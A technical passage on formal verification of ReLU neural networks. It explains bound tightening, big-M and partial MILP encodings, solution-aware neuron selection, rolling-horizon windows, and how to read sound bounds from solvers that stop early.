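Many neurons are so clearly active or inactive that interval arithmetic can prove it. Tjeng and colleagues avoid solving programs for these neurons with a method they call progressive tightening. The verifier has a list of bounding methods, sorted from cheap to expensive, and treats each neuron as follows:

1. Compute an upper bound with the cheapest method. If it is at most zero, the neuron is inactive, so stop.
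2. Compute a lower bound with the same method. If it is at least zero, the neuron is active, so stop.
3. If the sign is still undecided, repeat both steps with the next method, keeping the best bounds found so far.

The natural order is interval arithmetic, then an LP, then a MILP. Tjeng and colleagues describe all three but did not use the MILP in their experiments.

Once the sign of a neuron's input is fixed, the verifier can stop tightening its bounds without making the neuron's own encoding less precise, because the equations h = 0 and h = a contain neither l nor u. Similarly, when a network takes the largest of several values, as in a max-pooling layer, the verifier can stop tightening a value once its upper bound falls below another's lower bound, because it can never be the largest.

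The next table applies the full list to four second-layer neurons of the small network, without using the fact that they share the same sum. All their lower bounds are negative, so only the upper bounds can determine their signs.

| Bias | Interval upper bound | LP upper bound | MILP upper bound | Programs solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -4.5 | -0.5 | not needed | not needed | none |
| -2.25 | 1.75 | -0.25 | not needed | 1 LP |
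| -1.25 | 2.75 | 0.75 | -0.25 | 2 LPs, 1 MILP |
| -0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 LPs, 2 MILPs |

The verifier solves five LPs and three MILPs, compared with eight of each if it ran every program. The neuron with bias -0.5 takes the most work and is still unstable at the end. Any neuron that really changes sign will go through the whole list.

Tjeng and colleagues measured the saving from the interval step by removing it from their verifier, which then used LPs from the start. The average time to find bounds rose from 3.44 to 7.66 seconds per image. Despite the extra LPs, the main search visited the same number of nodes on average, and its time rose from 0.08 to 0.11 seconds.

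That classifier was a favourable case because robust training had left it with many stable neurons. On average, only 121 of its 4,804 ReLUs were still unstable after tightening, compared with 546 in a classifier with the same architecture trained on adversarial examples. In an ordinary deep network, interval arithmetic may prove far fewer neurons stable, and the verifier then has to solve programs for the rest.

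A method between interval arithmetic and the LP can help in such networks, as Tjeng and colleagues suggested. On fully connected digit classifiers from the benchmarks of the annual verification competition, Zhao and colleagues found that interval arithmetic left an average of 634 of about 756 neurons per query unstable. Back-substitution with CROWN left 302, and optimizing its slopes reduced this to 269. A verifier that ran back-substitution first would need to solve programs for fewer than half as many neurons. Zhao and colleagues instead started from interval bounds and relied on parallel hardware. Their programs, which include integer variables and cover a limited window of layers, reduced the number of unstable neurons to 102.

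*Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* notes that the quality of the initial interval bounds affects how efficient the tightening is. When a verifier works layer by layer, the initial bounds mainly determine how many programs it has to solve, because the bounds from each solved program replace them before the next layer uses them. If the verifier skips a neuron's program, that neuron's initial bounds stay in the model.

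### Stopping after one end of the range

Solving one program is often enough to fix a neuron's sign, so it helps to start with the bound that is more likely to do so. Progressive tightening always starts with the upper bound, which can prove a neuron inactive. This suits the networks that Zhao and colleagues tested, where 622 neurons per query were provably inactive on average and only 32 provably active. It is less suited to networks with mostly active neurons, such as the largest one that Tjeng and colleagues verified, a residual network for small colour photographs in which about 96,000 ReLUs were provably active and 9,500 provably inactive.

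The verifier's existing bounds are a better guide than a fixed rule for deciding whether to maximize or minimize first. For the neuron with bias -2.25, back-substitution gave [-4.25, 0.75]. The upper bound is much closer to zero, so the verifier should maximize first, and the result makes the minimization unnecessary. For the neuron with bias 1.5, the lower bound is closer to zero, so the verifier should minimize first.

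The solver doesn't always have to finish the program either. During a maximization, a MILP solver gradually lowers its proved upper bound on the maximum. Zhao and colleagues stop as soon as this bound reaches zero, since the neuron is then inactive and its exact maximum no longer matters. In a minimization, they stop once the proved lower bound rises above zero.

### Checking sampled inputs

None of these rules saves work on a neuron whose pre-activation takes both signs over the input box. A verifier can find many such neurons by running the network on a few inputs from the box and recording the pre-activations. If one input makes a neuron's pre-activation positive, every valid upper bound is positive, so maximization cannot prove the neuron inactive. Likewise, a negative value means that minimization cannot prove it active. If the samples include both signs, neither program can stabilize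 the neuron, even if it encodes the network exactly.

For the neuron with bias -0.5, two inputs show that the pre-activation can take either sign: it is -0.5 at x1 = x2 = 0 and 0.5 at x1 = 0, x2 = 1. Random inputs would probably show this too, but the pre-activation is positive in only one eighth of the box, so 20 uniformly random inputs all miss that part about 7% of the time. The verifier would then solve a maximization that cannot make the neuron stable. It would not reach a wrong answer, because the samples only affect which programs it solves, and every bound still comes from a sound method.

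Marabou evaluates concrete inputs as part of its LP tightening. Wu and colleagues say this implements an optimization from NNV, a tool for verifying neural networks and the control systems that use them. Their description of the component doesn't give the exact rule, so Marabou may not skip programs exactly as described above.

*NNV* (2020) also describes a way to solve fewer LPs without sampling. The tool represents the values a layer can take as a star set, which is a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed vectors, with linear constraints on the weights. Finding a neuron's exact range requires solving an LP over those constraints. NNV first estimates the range quickly from the separate range of each weight, like the interval step in progressive tightening, and skips the LP if the estimate already fixes the neuron's sign.

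### What a skipped program costs

Skipping a stable neuron does very little harm, because the LPs for later layers do not use its range. Any interval arithmetic for the next layer does use it, however. If a stably active neuron keeps an upper bound of 6 when an LP would have proved 4, interval arithmetic may fail to prove some later neurons stable. The verifier then has to solve a few more programs, but the bounds they produce are just as tight.

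An unstable neuron's bounds determine its triangle relaxation. If the verifier skips tightening those bounds because of the sampling check, every later program that contains the relaxation may be looser, even when the check is right that no program can stabilize the neuron.

In the small network, the check would skip both LPs for the neuron with bias -0.5. If its bounds come from back-substitution, the triangle keeps its gap of 1.25, and the third-layer neuron has an upper bound of 0.25 and stays unstable. Solving both LPs would still leave the neuron with bias -0.5 unstable, but it would reduce the gap to 0.75 and prove the third-layer neuron inactive.

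In this example, the maximization alone would reduce the gap to 0.94 and still prove the third-layer neuron inactive, because it lowers the triangle where the output is largest. The minimization alone would leave that neuron with an upper bound of 0.125, which is slightly too high to prove it inactive. A rule that treats both ends of a range alike can miss this difference. In a real network, however, it is rarely possible to tell beforehand which end a later layer will depend on.

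A reasonable compromise is to use the samples only to decide which neurons skip the MILPs. If a neuron has appeared in both phases, the verifier still solves its LPs, which narrow the triangle, but not its MILPs. This also gives up some tightness, since the MILPs would have cut the gap in the small network from 0.75 to 0.25. However, MILPs are much harder to solve than LPs, and they cannot remove the case split on a neuron already seen in both phases.

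A neuron's layer also matters, because a loose triangle relaxation in an early layer can affect every layer after it, while one in the last hidden layer affects only the outputs. Programs for early neurons are also smaller, since they contain fewer layers. Both are reasons to solve the programs for unstable neurons in early layers and, if some must be skipped, to skip those in later layers.

### Order within a layer

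If each program contains only earlier layers and is solved to optimality, the order of neurons within a layer does not affect the bounds. It can change the running time a little, because warm starts save more steps when consecutive optima are close.

The order can affect the bounds when the programs contain more of the network. The LP procedure of Grimstad and Andersson, for example, keeps the relaxation of the whole network in every program. If the query also limits the network's outputs, as it does when a verifier includes the negated postcondition in its programs, an improved bound on one neuron can lead to tighter bounds on other neurons in the same layer.

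Even so, more advanced orderings had no advantage over a fixed one in earlier verification experiments. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* cites those experiments and tightened the bounds of its 1,080 networks in a fixed order, without testing alternatives. The earlier work also considered a filter from general optimization, which skips a program if a known feasible solution already comes close to the current bound, since solving the program could then improve the bound by at most the remaining distance. The filter was of little use for neural networks because LP tightening improved almost every bound considerably.

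When a verifier has time to solve only some of the programs, it has to rank the neurons and start with the most useful ones, as VeriStable does during its search. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, faced a similar choice in Marabou. They wanted to add constraints that link several neurons, such as h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1 in the small network, but generating them for every neuron takes too long.

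Shmuel and Katz chose a small subset of neurons for joint constraints using branching heuristics, the scores that a verifier normally uses to decide which neuron to split next. These scores already identify neurons whose separate relaxations are too loose, so adding a joint constraint there first may avoid the split. On fully connected digit classifiers, the extended version of Marabou solved 49% more queries than the base version and reduced the running time by 17%. The same scores could also rank neurons for bounding programs, though Shmuel and Katz used them only for joint constraints. The gain may be smaller because a bounding program tightens one neuron's range and leaves its relaxation separate from the others.

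## Adding integer variables: full and partial MILP encodings

The linear program puts s in the small network between -1 and 2, although s ranges from 0 to 1. Both bounds are loose because the triangles allow a ReLU's output to lie above its graph. A mixed-integer program removes this slack by giving an unstable neuron a variable that must be 0 or 1. With one such variable for each of the three first-layer neurons, the solver finds the exact range of s. But each new variable can double the number of cases, so for a large network the verifier has to leave out some of these variables or put fewer layers in each program.

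### The big-M encoding

For an unstable neuron with pre-activation a, output h and bounds l and u, the encoding adds a binary variable z, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. Four inequalities connect the three variables:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ a
- h ≤ u·z
- h ≤ a - l·(1 - z)

Tjeng and colleagues prove that these constraints describe the ReLU exactly, by substituting the two values of z:

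- If z = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ a. Together with h ≥ a it forces h = a, and h ≥ 0 then rules out negative values of a. The third inequality only repeats that h is at most u.
- If z = 0, the third inequality becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0, and h ≥ a rules out positive values of a. The last inequality only repeats that a is at least l.

When a is zero, either value of z works, and h is 0 in both cases.

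The name refers to a large constant, usually written M, that switches a constraint off. Here the constants are u and -l. For the neuron of a1 in the small network, the last two inequalities are h1 ≤ 2·z1 and h1 ≤ x1 + x2 + 2·(1 - z1). A coefficient that is too small would make the verifier unsound. With h1 ≤ 1.5·z1, for example, the program would exclude the input x1 = x2 = 1, where h1 equals 2.

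### How loose bounds weaken the encoding

Coefficients that are too large leave the program's optimum unchanged, because all valid choices of l and u describe the same ReLU as long as z must be 0 or 1. They do affect how long the solver takes to find that optimum, because a MILP solver starts by letting each z take any value from 0 to 1 and solving the resulting LP.

Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) prove directly in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* that this relaxation is the triangle. As z grows, the limit u·z rises and the limit a - l·(1 - z) falls, so h is highest where they meet, at z = (a - l)/(u - l). Its value there is u·(a - l)/(u - l), which is the triangle's upper edge.

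If the verifier used bounds of -10 and 10 for all three first-layer neurons, the relaxation would allow h1 = h2 = 5 and h3 = 0 at x1 = x2 = 0, so its maximum for s would be 10 instead of 2. The exact maximum would still be 1, but the solver would have to close a gap of 9 instead of 1. This is why Tjeng and colleagues' verifier slowed down so much when they replaced l and u with one symmetric M.

Tight bounds also reduce the number of binaries, since a stable neuron needs none.

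### Exact ranges and their cost

If every unstable neuron before the target has a binary variable, each feasible solution contains exactly the pre-activations and outputs that the network computes from the solution's inputs. Some input in the box therefore attains the program's maximum, so the bound is exact. It is exact even if the earlier neurons have loose bounds, whereas in an LP those loose bounds also loosen the target's bound.

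A plain search for the maximum of s goes as follows:

1. With all binaries relaxed, the LP gives 2.
2. The solver splits on z1. The LP gives 1.5 both with the neuron of a1 active and with it inactive.
3. It splits each of these subproblems on z2. The four LPs give 0 if both neurons are active, 1 if exactly one is, and 0 if neither is.

After seven LPs, the solver has therefore shown that the maximum is 1 and found an input that attains it, such as x1 = 0 and x2 = 1. It never has to split on z3, because maximizing s already lowers h3 to ReLU(z3).

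The number of binary variables grows with the target neuron's depth. If each layer has 50 unstable neurons, a program for the second layer has 50 binaries and one for the fifth layer has 200. The number of combinations rises from 2^50 to 2^200. Solvers rule out most combinations without checking them individually, but the LP solved at each step also grows with the target's depth.

On one instance from the annual verification competition, Zhao and colleagues found that bounding the neurons of the third and fourth ReLU layers took more than four hours when they let the solver run to optimality. Solving a whole query as one MILP is also slow. On a digit classifier with only 500 ReLUs, Liao and colleagues gave the solver up to 10,000 seconds per image. It verified 40% of the images, although attacks suggested that up to 90% might be robust.

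### Binaries for only some neurons

A partial MILP makes z binary for a chosen set of unstable neurons and lets it take any value from 0 to 1 for the others. Its bounds are valid because relaxing a variable removes no solutions. Making another z binary can tighten a bound but never loosen it. With K binary variables, the solver needs at most 2^K LPs to cover all combinations of their values, however many unstable neurons the network has.

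For s, the result depends on which neurons get the binaries:

| Neurons with a binary | Maximum of s | Minimum of s |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | -1 |
| a3 | 2 | 0 |
| a1 | 1.5 | -1 |
| a1 and a2 | 1 | -1 |
| a1, a2 and a3 | 1 | 0 |

Adding a binary variable for a3 does not change the maximum of s. Since h3 has a negative weight in s, the LP already sets h3 to the true ReLU output, and the whole error comes from h1 and h2.

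A binary variable for a1 alone makes h1 exact. The optimum is then at x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, where h1 is 1 and the triangle relaxation still allows h2 to be 0.5 instead of 0. Adding a binary variable for a2 removes this error.

When minimizing s, the solver instead pushes h1 and h2 down to their true values and h3 up to the upper edge of its triangle, so the binary on a3 alone gives the exact minimum, 0. The verifier should therefore choose binaries separately for each objective, even for the lower and upper bounds of the same neuron.

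For the neuron with bias -1.25, a binary variable on a1 lowers the upper bound from 0.75 to 0.25, which is not enough to prove the neuron inactive. Binaries on both a1 and a2 lower it to -0.25, which proves the neuron inactive, so a binary on a3 is unnecessary for this proof.

### A stronger encoding for each neuron

The verifier can also reduce the number of binary variables it needs by encoding each relaxed neuron more tightly. The big-M encoding treats a neuron's weighted sum as a single quantity and ignores the ranges of the individual inputs. In *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (2021), Tsay, Kronqvist and colleagues proposed dividing the terms of the sum into groups, with one extra variable per group.

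If all of a neuron's inputs are in one group, the encoding is equivalent to big-M. If each input has its own group, the encoding's relaxation is the smallest convex region that contains the neuron's behaviour over the box of its inputs. Intermediate numbers of groups trade tightness against size. The verifier can also tighten the range of each group's partial sum, but this takes two more LPs per group.

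The neurons of a1 and a2 have only two inputs, so two groups are enough for the tightest version. For a2, its relaxation gives h2 ≤ x1 + 1 and h2 ≤ 1 - x2. These limits don't improve the plain LP's range for s, but they do help once the neuron of a1 has a binary:

- If the neuron of a1 is active, h1 + h2 ≤ (x1 + x2) + (1 - x2) = x1 + 1.
- If it is inactive, h1 = 0 and h2 ≤ x1 + 1, so the same limit holds.

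Since h3 is at least max(x1, 0), s is at most 1 - |x1| in both cases. One binary variable now gives the exact maximum of 1, while the big-M encoding needs two.

In experiments on finding adversarial examples and verifying robustness, Tsay and colleagues solved 25% more problems within an hour with their encoding than with big-M, and solved problems took less than half as long on average. Adding groups made the relaxations larger and slower to solve at each step of the search, so using as many groups as possible was not always best.

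### Choosing neurons by range and weight

*Divide and Slide* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2020) presented an early method that adds binary variables selectively while bounding hidden neurons layer by layer. In fully connected layers, the method ranks each neuron by the width of its range times the weight of its outgoing connection, and refines the top 20% in each layer.

This ranking cannot distinguish the useful binaries in the small network from the useless ones, because all three neurons score 4 for both the maximum and the minimum. The ranges of a1 and a2 are 4 wide and their weights in s are 1, while the range of a3 is 2 wide and its weight has magnitude 2.

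Huang and colleagues saw the number of integer variables as their method's main weakness, because bounding one neuron could involve hundreds. On one network, each round of refinement took about as long as the one before, even though each round added integer variables. They suspected that Gurobi was eliminating most of these variables before starting its search, which would mean the ranking had not picked the most important neurons.

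### Solution-aware scoring

Liao and colleagues choose the binaries separately for each target with a method they call solution-aware scoring (SAS). The verifier first solves the target's LP with no binaries. For each neuron in the layer just before the target, it then computes

score = w·(h* - max(0, a*)),

where w is the neuron's weight in the target's sum, and a* and h* are its pre-activation and output in the LP's solution. The bracket measures how far the solution lies above the true ReLU, and the weight converts this error into an error in the target. For a lower bound, the verifier applies the same rule to the negated objective.

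The LP maximizes s at x1 = x2 = 0, with h1 = h2 = 1 and h3 = 0, while all three pre-activations are 0. The scores for a1, a2 and a3 are therefore 1, 1 and 0. For the minimum, the scores are 0, 0 and 1. In both cases, the neurons with positive scores are the same ones whose binary variables make the bound exact.

The score only estimates the improvement. A single binary variable on a1 lowers the maximum by 0.5, not by 1. This LP also has more than one optimal solution, because x2 can take any value. If the solver returns x1 = 0 and x2 = 1 instead, a1 and a2 each score 0.5, which matches the true improvement.

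Liao and colleagues compared SAS with two global scores they adapted from BaB-SR and FSB, heuristics that choose which neuron a verifier splits next. A global score uses the neurons' bounds but not the LP's solution. Ignoring bias terms, it is the neuron's weight times the largest gap in its triangle, or 0 if the objective pushes the neuron's output down onto the ReLU. SAS instead uses the gap at the LP's solution, which can be much smaller. On s, the global scores for the maximum are also 1, 1 and 0.

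### Scoring neurons two layers back

The two kinds of score differ more when another ReLU lies between the candidate and the target. Making the candidate exact changes its output, which changes the pre-activations of the next layer, and these changes may or may not reach the target. For an upper bound, SAS follows them in four steps:

1. Find the change in the candidate's output, max(0, a*) - h*.
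2. Multiply it by the connecting weight to get the change in each next-layer pre-activation.
3. Find the change in each next-layer output. If that neuron has a positive weight in the target, the LP had placed its output on the triangle's upper edge, so the change is multiplied by the edge's slope, u/(u - l). If the weight is negative, the output was on the ReLU itself and follows the ReLU to its new value.
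4. Add up these changes, multiplied by their weights in the target. The score is the resulting fall in the target.

Suppose a candidate neuron with bounds of -1 and 1 feeds one middle neuron with weight -1, which in turn feeds the target with weight -1. In the LP's solution, the candidate's pre-activation is 0 and its output is 0.5. Encoding the candidate's ReLU exactly lowers its output by 0.5 and raises the middle neuron's pre-activation by 0.5. If the middle neuron's pre-activation was 1, the target falls by 0.5. If it was -1, the middle neuron stays inactive and the target doesn't change. SAS gives the candidate a score of 0.5 in the first case and 0 in the second, while a global score that uses a slope of 1/2 for the middle neuron gives 0.25 in both.

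Liao and colleagues prove that the SAS score is never smaller than the true improvement from adding that one binary. The four steps produce a new point that satisfies every constraint of the program in which the candidate is exact. The maximum of that program is at least the target's value at this point, so adding the binary can't lower the maximum by more than the score. If the score is zero, a binary on that neuron alone would not improve the bound, though it may help after other binaries have moved the optimum. The global scores lack this guarantee because they can be too low as well as too high.

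### How many binaries a program needs

Liao and colleagues tested the scores on CNN-B-Adv, a convolutional classifier with 16,634 ReLUs for small colour photographs. They measured the average width of the ranges in its fourth layer for one image. SAS needed 4 binaries per program to match Huang and colleagues' ranking with 24, and 10 to match a global score with 22. On a second image, the global score needed about three times as many as SAS. The roughly sixfold reduction that Liao and colleagues report comes from the comparison with Huang and colleagues' ranking, so it describes one layer of one network, though they found similar patterns for individual neurons and other images.

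A score that works well for choosing binary variables may work poorly for deciding the order in which the solver splits on them. With 60 binaries chosen by SAS, a program took 306 seconds with Gurobi's own branching order and 971 seconds when Gurobi was forced to follow the SAS ranking. That ranking is based on a single solution of the relaxed program, and the solution no longer applies in most branches. Using the more general order from a global score took 281 seconds.

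The next table shows how the number of binary variables affected the third layer of a digit classifier with five layers of 100 neurons, again for one image.

| Binaries per program | Time | Average width of the ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 s | 1.76 |
| 10 | 22.5 s | 1.37 |
| 20 | 42.1 s | 1.15 |
| 24 | 70.8 s | 1.08 |
| 29 | 373.1 s | 1.00 |
| 116 (maximum) | 3,300 s | 0.90 |

With 24 binary variables, the verifier achieved almost 80% of the possible reduction in about 2% of the time that all 116 required. Adding five more variables multiplied the time by five.

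Liao and colleagues used fewer binary variables in deeper layers because the programs there are larger. On the fully connected networks, each program had 48 binaries for the second layer, 21 to 24 for the third, 11 to 14 for the fourth and fewer still after that. They raised the number to between 14 and 17 for the output layer, which has few neurons and determines the result of the query. For each range, the verifier starts at the lower number and adds binaries for up to three more neurons if their scores exceed 0.01.

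Alternatively, a verifier can give every unstable neuron a binary variable and stop the solver at a time limit, using whatever bound it has proved by then. In one comparison, partial MILPs reduced the average range to 2.80 in 21 seconds, while full MILPs took 407 seconds to reach the same range. Given the same bounds for earlier layers, the full MILP gives a tighter bound if it finishes, but choosing a few binary variables in advance gave better bounds within any practical time.

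### Hybrid MILP compared with α,β-CROWN

Liao and colleagues built these programs into a verifier called Hybrid MILP. It first runs α,β-CROWN, a GPU-based verifier that combines back-substitution with a search over unstable neurons and had won the four most recent verification competitions. If α,β-CROWN doesn't settle the query within 10 seconds (30 on the two largest hard networks), Hybrid MILP computes partial-MILP bounds layer by layer on 20 CPU threads.

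The tests used five fully connected digit classifiers, with 500 to 3,000 ReLUs, and CNN-B-Adv, which has about 2 million parameters. None was trained to be easy to verify. The table gives the share of the first 100 images that each verifier left undecided and its average time per image. Refined β-CROWN is an earlier method that uses full MILPs to bound some neurons before the search.

| Network | α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s limit | Refined β-CROWN | Hybrid MILP |
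|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers of 100 | 50% (1,026 s) | 13% (92 s) | 13% (46 s) |
| 5 layers of 200 | 46% (930 s) | 9% (80 s) | 8% (71 s) |
| 8 layers of 100 | 58% (1,163 s) | 21% (102 s) | 15% (61 s) |
| 8 layers of 200 | 54% (1,083 s) | 16% (83 s) | 8% (78 s) |
| 6 layers of 500 | 50% (1,002 s) | could not run | 10% (402 s) |
| CNN-B-Adv | 20% (373 s) | could not run | 11% (417 s) |

On the network with eight layers of 200 neurons, raising α,β-CROWN's time limit from 30 to 2,000 seconds reduced the share of undecided queries only from 55% to 54%. Its search tree grows exponentially on such queries, so a longer search covers little more of it. The partial MILPs avoid one very large search by running thousands of small ones, which averaged between 0.4 and 1.4 seconds each at these perturbation sizes.

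Refined β-CROWN came close to Hybrid MILP on the two five-layer networks. Much of the improvement there evidently comes from accurate bounds on hidden neurons, whichever MILP is used to compute them. Choosing the binary variables well matters more on the larger networks, where a verifier can solve full MILPs for only some of the neurons or none.

Hybrid MILP's advantage over α,β-CROWN also depends on how hard the network is to verify. On a residual network with 107,496 ReLUs, trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN settled every image in about 2 seconds, leaving none for the partial MILPs. Hybrid MILP is also incomplete. With a fixed number of binary variables, its relaxation can be too loose to prove a true property, however long it runs.

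Earlier verifiers also used partial encodings. MIPplanet puts its binaries into one large program for the whole query, which needs many more binaries than a program for a single neuron. A 2023 method by Afzal, Gupta and Akshay bounds the same output repeatedly, adding binaries each time. According to Liao and colleagues, it handles only networks of about 500 neurons, because the later programs have many binaries and the rounds must run one after another. By contrast, partial MILPs for neurons in the same layer can run in parallel.

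### Including fewer layers

A verifier can also shorten the program by encoding fewer layers, while keeping every binary variable in those layers. Zhao and colleagues bound each neuron with a MILP that covers only the last few layers before it. They call this window a rolling horizon because it moves forward through the network as the verifier bounds each layer in turn.

With a window of three layers, for example, the programs for the second and third layers start from the network's inputs. The programs for the fourth layer start from the outputs of the first layer, and those for the fifth start from the outputs of the second. The program constrains each output at the start of the window only by its known range, and it includes a binary variable for every unstable ReLU inside the window.

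If the window for s contained only one layer, the program would treat h1, h2 and h3 as independent values in [0, 2], [0, 2] and [0, 1], and would return the interval range, [-2, 4]. A window of two layers includes the inputs and gives the exact range, [0, 1].

For a third-layer neuron, the same two-layer window no longer reaches the inputs. Its program includes the sum s, so it keeps the connection between second-layer neurons that share this sum. But it also allows h1 = 2, h2 = 0 and h3 = 0.5, which no input can produce, because h1 = 2 requires x1 = 1, and then h3 = 1. The previously computed range of s doesn't exclude this point, because s equals 1 there. A longer window would exclude it but require more binary variables.

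Huang and colleagues had already combined a window of this kind with their selected binaries. They proved that the bounds stay valid, but noted that with a window shorter than the network, the bounds are no longer guaranteed to approach the exact range as binaries are added. On their largest network, with more than 87,000 neurons, they could use a window of only two layers, and the output range shrank by just 2% to 4%.

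Zhao and colleagues tested windows of two, three and five layers on digit classifiers with three, five and seven layers. They could run the programs for a layer in parallel on several machines, and they stopped each program after 30 seconds.

The table compares their bounds with those of other methods on 85 competition instances. The last column shows how close an LP for the whole query comes to proving the property with each set of bounds. A value of zero or more would prove the property.

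| Method | Average width of a neuron's range | LP bound for the whole query |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 2,028 | -25,232 |
| Back-substitution (CROWN) | 96.2 | -1,169 |
| Back-substitution with optimized slopes | 53.5 | -578 |
| MILPs with all earlier layers | 12.9 | -0.64 |
| MILPs with a rolling horizon | 12.4 | -24.8 |

Programs with all earlier layers contain more information, so they could never give wider ranges than the rolling horizon if the solver always finished. Their ranges were slightly wider on average, probably because the solver gets further with a smaller program within the 30-second limit. The extra layers still helped with the final proof, where their LP bound was much closer to zero. When a MILP solver completed the proof, the rolling horizon settled 80 instances and the method with all earlier layers settled 79.

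Three of the settled instances, numbers 48, 78 and 83 in the benchmark, had been difficult for leading complete verifiers. No complete verifier in the competition had solved number 48, which the rolling-horizon method settled in under five minutes. On this instance, the method proved no neuron in the third or fourth ReLU layer stable with a two-layer window. With a three-layer window, it proved almost as many neurons stable as the programs that included all earlier layers.

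### Later methods

SAS has replaced ranking by range and weight as the way to select binary variables. The comparison with branch-and-bound verifiers is less certain because those verifiers have also improved. The α,β-CROWN runs in the table above did not use the cutting planes that Zhang and colleagues added in 2022. On CNN-B-Adv, the version with cutting planes had verified 48.5% of a slightly easier set of images, compared with 46.5% for the version without them. Liao and colleagues could not test the version with cutting planes because it requires CPLEX, another commercial solver, but they inferred from these figures that Hybrid MILP is more accurate.

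Newer verifiers have moved further away from solving a MILP for each neuron. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) derives cutting planes from the verifier's search, and *Clip-and-Verify* tightens neuron bounds during the search without an LP solver. Both still derive their relaxations from the big-M encoding, with binary variables only for unstable neurons. Liao and colleagues' comparison includes neither, so the undecided rates for Hybrid MILP show its advantage over an older verifier.

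The 2026 extension of Marabou by Shmuel and Katz uses a similar selection to build constraints that link several neurons. It picks two or three unstable neurons in one layer, bounds an expression involving all of them for each combination of active and inactive states, and keeps the weakest bound as a new linear constraint. Many later LPs can reuse this constraint, whereas a partial MILP must repeat its case distinctions for every target.

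Selecting neurons was essential here too. The extended Marabou solved 301 of 344 queries, but a variant that generated joint constraints for nearly all unstable neurons solved only 94 within the same time limit. Shmuel and Katz did not test their method against SAS or the rolling horizon, so it is unclear which of the three is most effective for a given amount of solver time.

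## Setting time limits and keeping the bounds sound

Exact bounds for the neurons of a deep layer can take hours to compute, so a verifier has to stop some bounding programs before they finish. A stopped program can still give a valid bound if the verifier reads the right number from the solver. Even a finished program can give an invalid bound, because solvers calculate with rounded numbers and accept slight violations of the constraints.

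### The incumbent and the proved bound

During its search, a MILP solver tracks the incumbent, which is the best feasible solution found so far, and the proved bound, which is a limit that no feasible solution's objective value can pass. In a maximization, the true maximum is at least the incumbent's value and at most the proved bound.

Suppose a second-layer neuron in the small network has a bias of -0.75. The true maximum of s is 1, so the neuron's pre-activation can be as high as 0.25. The verifier stops the solver when the incumbent for s is 0.6 and the proved bound is 1.4.

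| Value used for s | Upper bound on the pre-activation | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent, 0.6 | -0.15 | inactive, which is wrong |
| True maximum, 1 | 0.25 | unstable |
| Proved bound, 1.4 | 0.65 | unstable |

If the verifier used the incumbent as the upper bound, it would replace the neuron's output with zero. It would then overlook the input x1 = 0, x2 = 1, where the output is 0.25, and might answer UNSAT although this input is a counterexample. The proved bound of 0.65 excludes no input and is still tighter than the LP's 1.25. When minimizing, the incumbent lies above the true minimum, so again only the proved bound is safe.

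In a maximization, the proved bound is the largest optimum among the LP relaxations of the open subproblems, or the incumbent if that is larger. In the plain search for the maximum of s, the first LP gives 2, and splitting on the neuron of a1 creates two subproblems whose LPs each give 1.5. If the solver finishes one and finds a maximum of 1, the proved bound stays at 1.5 until the solver has also worked on the other.

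Solvers often find the best solution well before they can prove that it is the best. In an example from the documentation of MIPVerify, which implements Tjeng and colleagues' method, Gurobi searched for the smallest perturbation that makes a small network classify an image of a 7 as a 9. The size of a perturbation is its largest change to any pixel. Because this is a minimization, the proved lower bound rises towards the answer.

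| Time | Incumbent | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 0.0711 | 0 |
| 15 s | 0.0540 | 0.0045 |
| 30 s | 0.0540 | 0.0220 |
| 38 s | 0.0461 | 0.0325 |
| 50 s | 0.0461 | 0.0395 |
| 52 s | 0.0461 | 0.0461 |

On a program that covered a whole query with 60 binary variables, Gurobi had the final answer after 38 seconds and needed another 14 to prove it. The proved bound stayed at zero for at least the first 12 seconds, so a time limit under 12 seconds would have yielded nothing useful. Many bounding programs are easier, but a very short limit can waste time on them too.

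### LPs stopped early

An unfinished LP may not give a valid bound, depending on the algorithm. In the primal simplex method, the current value belongs to a feasible solution, like an incumbent. For example, a warm-started maximization of s can begin at s = -1, where the minimization ended. If the solver runs out of time there, the current value of -1 is not a valid upper bound, because s can reach 1.

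The dual simplex method approaches the maximum from above. Once it has feasible dual weights, they give an upper bound, and each later step keeps or improves it. If the solver stopped at the weights that give back-substitution's bound of 3 for s, that bound would still be valid. Interior-point methods may satisfy neither the original nor the dual constraints until they are nearly finished.

A verifier that doesn't control the algorithm should therefore keep the neuron's previous bound when an LP stops early. If it can read the dual weights, it can also compute a valid bound from them.

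### What to do with each solver status

When a solver stops, it returns a status code that gives the reason. The table uses the statuses in Gurobi's *Constants* and gives a safe response to each for a bounding program that contains only the input box and the network.

| Status | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | The solver finished within its tolerances | Use the proved bound |
| Time, node or work limit; interrupted | The solver stopped early | For a MILP, use the proved bound if it is tighter than the old one; for an LP, keep the old one |
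| User objective limit | The incumbent or the proved bound reached a value set beforehand | Use the proved bound |
| Cutoff | No solution is better than a value set beforehand | Use that value as the bound |
| Infeasible, unbounded, or one of the two | The model contains an error or has numerical trouble | Keep the old bound and investigate |
| Suboptimal or numeric | The solver could not reach its required accuracy | Keep the old bound |

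MIPVerify's *Core Operations* describes a similar procedure. The tool starts with a bound from interval arithmetic. If the solver reaches its time limit, the tool returns the better of this bound and the solver's proved bound. For any status other than optimal or time limit, it issues a warning and returns the interval bound. If the status is optimal but the result is no better than the interval bound, it raises an error. An exact optimum can never be looser than the interval bound, so this check catches mistakes in the model or the calculation.

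When the solver reports an optimal status, however, MIPVerify returns the solution's objective value instead of the proved bound. The two can differ slightly, because Gurobi by default stops when the gap between them is at most 0.01% of the objective value. Suppose a verifier maximizes a weighted sum and then adds the neuron's bias of -1.25. The solver could stop with an objective value of 1.24995 and a proved bound of 1.25005. Using the objective value, the verifier would compute an upper bound of -0.00005 and treat the neuron as inactive, while the proved bound gives 0.00005 and leaves the neuron unstable. Always reading the proved bound avoids this problem without extra computation.

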